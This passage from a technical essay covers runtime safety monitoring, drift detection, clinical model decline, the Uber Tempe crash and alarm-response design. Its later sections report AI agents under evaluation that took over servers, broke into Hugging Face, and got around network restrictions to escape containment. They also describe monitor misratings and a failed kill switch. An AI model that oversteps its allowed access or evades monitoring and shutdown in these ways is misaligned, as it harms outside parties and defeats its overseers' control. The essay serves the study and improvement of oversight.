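An error by the model does not always endanger the system. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they changed the pole's weight, the cart's movements became very different from those in training, but on average the controller still kept the pole upright. They therefore propose monitoring the safety property itself, such as keeping a minimum distance from every obstacle.

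One monitor uses a system's last five states to predict the next five. It calculates a safety margin by subtracting the required distance from the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle. In one test, a model car drives along a corridor and has to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. If the predicted distances are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4 metres, the margin is 0.1 metres. The monitor compares this margin with an allowance for prediction error, which it sets by adaptive conformal prediction. If the allowance is 0.15 metres, the monitor raises an alarm, even though all five predicted distances are above 0.3 metres.

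A large allowance causes many false alarms, so Lin and colleagues also collect the cases that the monitor predicted badly and train additional predictors on them. The following results are for the hardest conditions, before and after this retraining:

| Condition | Share of violations predicted | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model car, 5 of 21 lidar rays missing | 56% → 94% | 92% → 76% |
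| Model car, strong lidar noise | 96% → 98% | 61% → 79% |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles instead of one | 97% → 98% | 54% → 59% |

After retraining, alarms came nearly five time steps before a violation on average, and five was the maximum. An earlier method, which tolerates only a limited change in the data, predicted 45% to 77% of the violations in these conditions without retraining.

When lidar rays were missing, however, the monitor did well only after it had learned from that fault. It missed 44% of the violations when it first encountered the fault, and a real car might be wrecked before it collected the data the monitor needs to learn.

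The monitor also receives the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. This makes it a poor substitute for monitoring perception, because if a camera network overlooks a pedestrian, the monitor cannot predict the distance to that pedestrian. It would work better as a second check that could let a vehicle ignore an unfamiliar image when nothing is near enough to hit.

### Object detection and realistic shifts

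*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors that leave the network unchanged and concludes that none covers all the risks. Input monitors work for obvious anomalies but are less reliable for subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Monitors of the network's internal activity reveal more but often need a lot of computation. Output monitors are simple but less reliable when the network is overconfident.

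Most of these methods were developed for classifiers, which give one answer per image. Dario and colleagues found very few for object detection, the task that matters most for a car. A detector can be right about four objects in an image and wrong about a fifth. Missed objects are especially hard to catch, because a monitor that checks the activations behind each predicted box has nothing to check if there is no box. A monitor can instead check the layers that process the whole scene. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a study of lidar-based detectors by Yatbaz and colleagues, in which activations from earlier layers revealed missed objects better than those from the final layer.

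The test data are often very different from real driving. Of the 16 monitors in Schotschneider and colleagues' overview, six are for object detectors, and six were tested on images of handwritten digits. Only one explicitly targets fog and rain. The runway experiment is closer to a real application, but it uses digital filters to corrupt the images. Dario and colleagues also left out the collection's real landing footage because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images.

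Real changes can also affect what a scene contains without affecting image quality. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an overturned truck, a familiar object in an unusual position. Removing noise or switching to a backup sensor doesn't help with such a scene, and its brightness and contrast may be normal. The pickup that two Waymo cars hit while it was being towed backwards is a similar case. Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor against every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because good results on one threat may not carry over to another, just as good results on one kind of blur did not carry over to the next in the runway experiment.

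## Detecting gradual loss of performance

A monitor that scores inputs one at a time can miss a slow decline. If a model's error rate rises from 2% to 4%, each new error may look just like the old ones, and only a count over many cases reveals the change.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift can affect the inputs, how often each answer is the correct one, or the relation between input and answer. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) call these data drift, label drift and concept drift in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) explains that in label drift, strictly defined, the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same.

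Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a month, and a model predicts flu for everyone with a fever and for nobody else:

| | Fever, flu | Fever, no flu | No fever, flu | No fever, no flu | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | 20 | 20 | 880 | 40 |
| Data drift: twice as many fevers | 160 | 40 | 18 | 782 | 58 |
| Label drift: half as much flu | 40 | 21 | 10 | 929 | 31 |
| Concept drift: a new strain | 40 | 60 | 60 | 840 | 120 |

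If twice as many patients have fevers, the model is as accurate as before for each kind of patient, but its overall accuracy falls because more patients are in the group for which it is less accurate. If half as many have flu, the model makes fewer errors overall, but the share of its flu predictions that are correct drops from 80% to 65%.

In the last row, a new strain of flu often causes no fever, while another virus does. The clinic still sees 100 patients with a fever and 100 with flu, but the model's errors have tripled. Its inputs, predictions and confidence are the same as at first, so no monitor that relies on them can detect the change. Naveed and colleagues note that when true answers are missing, engineers track inputs and predictions instead. That would detect the extra fevers but not the new strain.

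### The cumulative-sum test

When true answers, or labels, arrive later, for instance from a laboratory, engineers can track errors directly. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, updates a score S after each labelled case:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t)))

Here x_t records whether the model was right, p₀ is the probability of that result at the normal error rate, and p₁ is its probability at the raised rate. The test raises an alarm when S passes a threshold.

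For a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, each error adds log(0.04/0.02), or 0.693, to the score, and each correct answer subtracts 0.0206. One error outweighs about 33 correct answers. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long period of good performance doesn't offset a later decline. At an error rate of 2%, the score falls by an average of 0.0063 per case and stays near zero, while at 4% it rises by an average of 0.0079 per case.

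*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that with a threshold of h, the average run before a false alarm is at least e^h cases. A threshold of log(100,000), or about 11.51, is therefore enough to keep false alarms to at most one per 100,000 cases on average. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the approximate delay as the threshold divided by the average gain. Here the delay is 11.51/0.00793, or roughly 1,450 labelled cases, with about 58 errors among them instead of the usual 29. Because e^h is a cautious limit, a threshold tuned by simulation could be lower and raise the alarm sooner. But *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that no other test can do much better in the worst case when false alarms have to be very rare.

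The delay depends heavily on the size of the change. The same test would detect a jump to 8% in about 320 cases, but a rise to 2.5% could go unnoticed for a very long time, because the score tends to fall while the error rate is below 2.9%. Changes in the rate of rare errors take longer to detect. If an error's rate doubles from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a test designed for that change needs about 300,000 labelled cases at the same threshold.

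Late labels add to the delay. A clinic with 50 patients a day sees 1,450 in 29 days, but if each label takes 90 days to arrive, the alarm comes almost four months after the decline began. Labels can also mislead when doctors act on a warning and prevent the illness it predicted. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adapts the test to address this problem.

Developers rarely know the old and new error rates exactly. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) shows that this need not matter much when false alarms have to be very rare. The difference between the new behaviour and the closest acceptable behaviour limits how quickly the change can be detected. If any error rate up to 2% is acceptable and the new rate is 4%, the comparison is again between 2% and 4%.

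The test can also add up evidence other than errors. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it to a language model's text, one token at a time, to find where invented content begins. Replacing a simple score with a better one shortened the detection delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the scores instead of judging each token separately shortened it by a further 4.5.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

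Checking a model repeatedly with an ordinary statistical test makes a false alarm increasingly likely. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 14 independent checks is just over 50%. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found that the false alarm rate of repeated tests without a correction far exceeded the nominal 5%.

Some sequential tests avoid this by tracking evidence like a gambler's money in a fair game. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by p₁/p₀ after each labelled case, which means by 2 after an error and by about 0.98 after a correct answer. If the error rate is still 2%, the average factor is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.9796 = 1, so the expected score stays at 1. Such a score is called a martingale, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. An operator who sets the alarm at 20 can therefore check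 the score after every case, for years, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm.

The drawback is that the stake shrinks while the error rate stays at 2%, typically to about 0.002 units after 1,000 cases. If the rate then doubles to 4%, the stake will take about 1,180 more cases to reach 20 units, compared with about 380 if the rate had been 4% from the start.

Conformal martingales apply the same betting to data with an unknown distribution. The monitor scores how strange each new case is and calculates a p-value, roughly the share of cases so far that are at least as strange. If the data are exchangeable, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The monitor bets on small p-values, for example by multiplying its stake by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.05 raises the stake by 45%, and one of 0.9 cuts it by 40%. The average factor is again 1 if the data are exchangeable. Comparing each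 input with all earlier inputs can reveal data drift. Comparing each input only with earlier inputs that have the same true answer can reveal concept drift, as *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) explains.

After a change, however, the new kind of case gradually fills the comparison pool and stops looking strange. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes newer methods that compare every case with a fixed reference set instead. Reusing the same set makes the p-values depend on one another. With a single reference case, for example, the first new case has a 1/2 chance of being stranger than the reference case. If it is, the chance for the next new case rises to 2/3, because the reference case is probably less strange than most. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) derives a formula for these chances and bets against them, which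 restores the guarantee on false alarms.

An alarm from a conformal martingale shows that the data have changed, but the change may be harmless. The martingale can also miss serious harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) points out that if conditions already differ from the training data on the first day of use, the cases seen in use are all alike and the martingale's value never grows. In its simulations, when the shift came soon after the start, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it, even though it cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

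### Estimating accuracy without true answers

If no labels arrive, engineers can try to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, usually its largest softmax probability. For example, a model might have been right on 90% of its test cases with an average confidence of 94%, but have an average confidence of 85% on this month's cases.

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) finds that this is usually too high, and compares it with the difference of confidences, which uses the fall in average confidence to predict the fall in accuracy. Average thresholded confidence, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test cases above it equals the test accuracy, then uses the share of new cases above it as the estimate. In this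 example, the threshold might be 0.7, with 90% of test cases and 76% of this month's cases above it, giving an estimated accuracy of 76%.

| Estimator | Estimated accuracy | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 85% | Confidence matches accuracy on the new cases |
| Difference of confidences | 90 − (94 − 85) = 81% | Accuracy falls by as much as confidence |
| Average thresholded confidence | 76% | The share above the threshold still equals the accuracy |

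Other estimators rest on different assumptions. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) treats confident predictions as correct, gives the rest random labels, and measures how strongly the resulting errors would change the model in training. This assumes the model makes mistakes mostly when its confidence is low. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, assume that a good model is confident and spreads its predictions over all the classes. This is doubtful when one class dominates the data, and they study a separate version for that case.

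*Leveraging Unlabeled Data* shows that no such estimator can work for every shift. At the clinic, the model's inputs and confidence are identical before and after the new strain arrives, so every estimator gives the same accuracy both times, even though the true accuracy has fallen from 96% to 88%.

Labelling a random sample of recent cases avoids these assumptions. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) states that the number of labels needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the model or on how the data have changed. By a standard formula, about 740 labels are enough to put the estimate within five percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% probability. Getting within one point takes about 18,400.

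### A risk score for American veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses an algorithm called CAN to rank more than five million patients by their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Its developers trained it on data from 2016, and the VA deployed it in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated five years of scores with the original formula and compared them with what happened to the patients. In the table, flagged patients are the 10% with the highest scores.

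| Scores from December | Patients who went into hospital or died | Flagged patients who did so | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 89.9% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 89.8% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 89.9% |

Kolla and colleagues estimate that the rise in the false positive rate between the first and last rows added 18,288 false positives. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because it mostly reflects the 88% of patients whom the algorithm correctly left unflagged. The area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well the scores rank patients, was also stable.

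Most of the decline looks like label drift. The algorithm flags a tenth of the patients every year, so when fewer patients fall seriously ill, more of its flags are wrong. Even if it had kept finding the same share of the patients who went into hospital or died, the 18.3% would have fallen to about 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues also found large shifts in 19 inputs, such as telehealth use and hospital stays, but a version trained without the affected inputs declined just as much.

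The paper links the decline to the COVID-19 pandemic, but about two thirds of it had already appeared in the scores from December 2019. The outcomes for those scores were measured in March 2020, when the pandemic had only just reached the United States, so something else probably contributed.

The VA had more than enough data to detect the decline. A cumulative-sum test designed for this change would need about 2,000 flagged patients with known outcomes, and the algorithm flags more than 500,000. But the test would have to track the share of flags that are wrong, because a test on overall accuracy would have missed the decline.

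The decline also distorted a measure of care quality, the share of flagged veterans who receive palliative care. That share stayed close to 3% from 2018 to 2020, but the mix of patients behind it changed: false positives rose from 61% to 69% of the flagged veterans who received palliative care.

Other medical models have held up better. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* found no drift over a year from October 2021 in a tool for deciding on blood cultures, despite 328 COVID-19 patients of a kind absent from its training data. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis ranked patients equally well from year to year, but in some uses their predicted probabilities no longer matched how often the illness occurred. Performance can also decline abruptly. In *Stable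 clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, one model's performance fell from October to December 2015, when US hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes.

In an often-cited study, Vela and colleagues found that performance declined in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset they tested. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that this doesn't mean 91% of deployed tools will get worse.

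### What hospitals check

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2024 survey, 71% of US hospitals used predictive models built into their patient record systems. Of these, 79% evaluated or monitored models after deployment, but only 58% did so for all or most of them, and 18% answered that they didn't know. Actual monitoring may be less common, since a single evaluation after installation counted as a yes and only 51% of hospitals took part.

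Three quarters of the hospitals with such models made several groups accountable for evaluating them, most often a special committee and the heads of departments. Shared accountability can leave nobody in charge of the routine work. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, describes this problem.

### Silent changes to hosted language models

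Companies that build on a language model often reach it over the internet, so the provider can change it without telling them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap test for such changes. The test sends the model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, because the provider's computers process each request alongside others. The test therefore compares averages over two sets of requests, then shuffles the requests between the sets many times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

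In laboratory tests, this method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for two older, less sensitive methods.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 hosted models hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per model per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where users might expect stability. No provider confirmed a change. Two replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish an update to the model from new hardware, or a harmful change from a harmless one. One suspected change was probably a superficial change in how the provider turned tokens into text. The method also works only where providers return the probabilities, as they did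 for 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a large gateway.

A product can get worse even if the hosted model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and announced this in the product. A bug then kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and a new instruction limited the length of its answers. Because the hosted model was unaffected, a tracker like Chauvin and colleagues' would have found nothing. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first either, and several weeks of testing before the length limit went live had shown no decline. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction. A company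 that depends on such a product needs to regularly rerun its own tasks, with known correct answers, through the whole product.

### Repairing, restricting or withdrawing the model

The right response depends on the cause. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's output probabilities without changing how it ranks cases, suits label drift. When flu becomes half as common in the clinic, the odds that a random patient has it fall from 1/9 to 1/19. If a patient with a fever used to have an 80% chance of flu, multiplying their odds by the same factor gives the correct new probability of 65%. But recalibration would not have changed which veterans the VA flagged, because the CAN score depends only on each patient's rank. The VA could instead have flagged fewer people.

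Recalibration would correct the model's probabilities for the new strain, lowering the probability of flu to 40% with a fever and raising it to 7% without one, but the model still could not identify the 60 flu patients who have no fever. Identifying them would require retraining on recent cases, probably with additional symptoms as inputs. Kolla and colleagues likewise recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones.

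If the decline is limited to certain conditions, such as images from a new scanner, the operator can exclude those conditions from the operating envelope and keep using the model for other cases. If errors are dangerous or nobody can find the cause, the remaining option is to withdraw the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* ties the choice between these responses to the level of risk, and *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends deciding in advance which thresholds should trigger a warning and which should stop the model.

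Retraining can also introduce new errors, much as Waymo's August 2025 software update led some cars to drive past stopped school buses. Updates to language models have similar effects. The opinion article *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) cites a study by Ma, Yang and Kästner in which 58.8% of prompt and model combinations lost accuracy after an update, and 10.9% of individual predictions got worse. A model can also learn the wrong lesson when it is retrained on records that its own warnings have influenced.

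*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, therefore advises developers to find the cause of a decline first and, after any change to the model, to repeat every test done before the original deployment. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a less strict plan for a tool that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance. Under this plan, the developers retrain the tool every six months, and at once if it misses any of four targets, such as finding at least 55% of the resistant samples. The new version replaces the old one only if its AUC on recent data is at least as high. That rule would stop many bad updates, but AUC measures only how well the model ranks samples. A new version could pass and still miss more resistant bacteria at the threshold the laboratory uses, so the developers should also require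 it to meet the four targets before it goes into use.

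## Turning an alarm into a decision in time

When a monitor in a car or on a software agent raises an alarm, there may be only seconds or minutes to respond, whereas a hospital whose risk model is slowly getting worse has weeks to decide what to do. The alarm is also often false, so the response has to balance the downsides of an unnecessary stop against the harm of a late one.

### A threshold from costs

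Suppose there is a probability p that the danger is real. If the operator intervenes and nothing was wrong, the intervention costs C_false. If the operator does nothing and the danger was real, the harm costs C_miss. The expected cost of intervening is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

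Suppose that pausing a company's software agent needlessly costs $20 in lost work, while a dangerous action that goes through costs $20,000 on average. The company should then pause the agent whenever the probability of a dangerous action is above 20/20,020, or about 0.1%. That means pausing it even when it is 99.8% likely that nothing is wrong.

C_miss should include only the harm that the intervention would prevent. If a late pause saves a tenth of the $20,000, the threshold rises to about 1%. The preventable harm includes harm to outsiders, which operators can easily leave out because they don't pay for it.

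### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

The probability p depends on how common the danger is as well as on how good the monitor is. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous actions but also raises an alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. A million actions then give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

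Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, but that is 0.94%, well above the 0.1% threshold, so the company should pause the agent at every alarm. The pauses prevent $1.9 million of harm, and the unnecessary ones cost about $200,000. But if a dangerous action cost only $1,000, the threshold would be 2%, and the company would do better to ignore this monitor.

The alarms interrupt only 1% of all actions, but if people review each one for three minutes, they spend about 505 hours, almost all of it on false alarms. Someone who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms is likely to look less carefully at the next one, an effect called alarm fatigue. If tired reviewers dismiss half of the real alarms, the monitor and its reviewers together catch 47.5% of the dangerous actions instead of 95%. Reviewers may dismiss even more than half, since the testers in Anthropic's study of command approvals stopped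 far fewer than half of the dangerous commands.

### Spending time to gain certainty

Waiting for confirmation can reduce false alarms. Suppose a car's obstacle monitor has the same error rates and brakes only after two alarms in a row. If its errors in successive frames were independent, the false alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%. A system can also send each alarm to a slower check that has more information. The table is based on a check that keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones.

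| Rule | Dangers caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on one alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | None |
| Wait for two in a row | 90 | 100 | 47% | 0.1 seconds at ten frames a second |
| Use a slower second check | 86 | 500 | 15% | However long the check takes |

Errors in successive frames are rarely independent, though. A plastic bag that looks like an obstacle in one frame usually looks like one in the next. If half of the false alarms persist this way, there will still be more than 50 alarms for each real danger. Waiting also makes no sense when an agent issues a single command to delete a folder, because no second command will follow to confirm or contradict the alarm.

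OpenAI uses a second check for its own agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the extra computation is about 20% of that used by the work covered. The delay from the second check does little harm if the program holds the suspicious action until the check is finished, but an agent that carries on in the meantime has time to do damage.

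Graded responses avoid some of this waiting, because a mild response is worthwhile at a lower probability of danger than a drastic one. Suppose slowing a car gently for no reason does 1 unit of harm, braking hard for no reason does 100, and a collision that either could prevent does 1,000. Compared with doing nothing, slowing is worthwhile when the probability of a collision is above 0.1%, and hard braking when it is above 9%. Slowing early also gives the monitor more time and shortens the braking distance. But the system must be able to skip the gentle step when danger is sudden, or it will brake hard too late.

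Someone has to settle these responses in advance. Dai and colleagues recommend tying every safety signal to a specified action and to a named person responsible for escalation. That way, no time is lost in an emergency finding out who may decide.

### The time budget

A stop prevents harm only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until the harm occurs.

For example, if a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 43.3 metres to stop and an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead, the car can travel 16.7 metres before it has to brake. Detection and decision together can therefore take at most 0.83 seconds. Each extra frame used to confirm the detection takes up 0.1 seconds of that.

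### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

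The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had introduced it because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

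When it ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact, and the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop from 44 mph. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if that could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

Recognising the danger took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds available, so most of the time had gone before the suppression began. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then a little over 20 metres from the woman, and stopping from 43 mph takes about 21 metres even with the hardest possible braking. The software could use only about three quarters of that braking force and had to build it up gradually. Within those limits, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to roughly 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact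 speed would have been roughly 25 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Volvo's system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact. The car missed her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

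Uber later removed action suppression and let the system brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The company reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. At those speeds, at least, the one-second delay seems to have prevented very little unnecessary braking.

### Human supervision and takeover times

Uber's design relied on the operator to act when the software did not. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond. But the operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit the woman.

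Footage from inside the car shows that the operator repeatedly looked away from the road. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds. In about the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

On the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. At 44 mph, a car covers about 59 metres in three seconds. One response by one person doesn't establish a typical takeover time, but it shows that an alert 0.2 seconds before impact was of little use.

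The NTSB cites research that found people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it seldom fails, an effect known as automation complacency. This operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Developers who reduce false alarms to avoid alarm fatigue can therefore still end up with an inattentive operator.

Uber had instructed its operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, but it rarely checked the video from inside its cars. It caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had reviewed this operator's recordings. Uber had also gone from two people per car to one in the autumn of 2017. After the crash, it went back to two, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the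 person in that seat looks away for several seconds.

### The Hugging Face timeline

Supervisors can have more time to respond to a software agent than to a car, but the extra time helps only if someone uses it. This timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report, and the date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

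| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff trace this to an evaluation, and the on-call team advises that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal software server, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
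| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity linked to an evaluation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model that did most of the damage. |

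According to OpenAI's report, the company detected the misbehaviour on 19 July and discovered its part in the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. Other accounts differ on which of these dates to give for the discovery. The alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

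By then the attack had been over for a week. Hugging Face had ended it two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI's best early opportunity was probably the 27 June alert, which was correct and which staff traced to the right evaluation. The mistake was letting the evaluation continue. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

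The company also says that it has since begun monitoring written reasoning, and that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but a monitor built after an incident has an advantage in detecting it.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since made pausing the default when responders are unsure about a particularly severe alert. Under the new rule, which Digital Trends reported in September 2026, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the evaluation kept running. Had the rule applied to that alert, staff could not have dismissed it as false, because their own investigation had confirmed the activity.

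The 30 minutes cover only the decision. OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. Even if both targets are met, an hour could pass before the decision to pause, and carrying it out takes more time. That would have been fast enough to interrupt an attack that unfolded over several days, but individual steps in the attack were much faster. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC. By 05:04, 29 minutes later, the agents had live production credentials on their shared message board.

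An incident on 20 September showed that a quick alert doesn't guarantee a quick stop. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an agent in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitor flagged this about 15 minutes later, and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. The stopping mechanism may have caused part of the delay, since the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) states that the kill switch failed.

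Mediafax reports that OpenAI also found similar cases whose severity its monitoring had rated too low. This seriously weakens a rule that applies only to severe alerts. In some other cases, an agent that had reached the outside was assessed as not having done so because it had failed to find what it wanted.

### Automatic stopping or human confirmation

The choice between pausing first and asking first depends on how much harm can occur during the review. Pausing first is cheaper when

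p × (harm during the review) > (1 − p) × C_false.

A pause costs $20 and only one in 106 of the monitor's alarms is real, so the company should pause the agent before reviewing an alarm if the agent could do more than about $2,100 of damage during the review. After the slower second check, about 15% of alarms are real and the threshold falls to about $117, so a better monitor strengthens the case for stopping automatically.

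Often the best arrangement is for the monitor to pause the system and a person to decide whether to resume it. OpenAI does this with agents that work for long periods. The monitor reviews the agent's whole course of action and can pause the session, and the user can resume it if the alarm was false. The person can still use knowledge that the monitor lacks, such as whether someone had authorised an unusual action, but the agent can't do more damage during the review. Alarm fatigue remains a problem, because a user who has dismissed many false alarms may resume a dangerous session out of habit.

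OpenAI's 30-minute rule still relies on people to make the pause. The company is working on a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it alerts do not respond within a short period. It eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems and milder responses for lesser ones, The Next Web (2026) reports. If the stopping mechanism works, automatic stopping would remove delays like the one in September between the start of the human review and the stop. It would not help with an incident that the monitor misses or rates as minor. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga similarly argues in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

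A car in traffic can't pause without risk, because unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. But there is often no time for a human to confirm the alarm. The designers therefore have to set a threshold for the probability of a collision before the car goes on the road, and the system has to brake without confirmation once the probability exceeds it.

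## Stopping a system and leaving it safe

Stopping a system can itself do harm. The safe state, and the time the system needs to reach it, depend on what the system is doing at the time.

### Why switching off is not always safe

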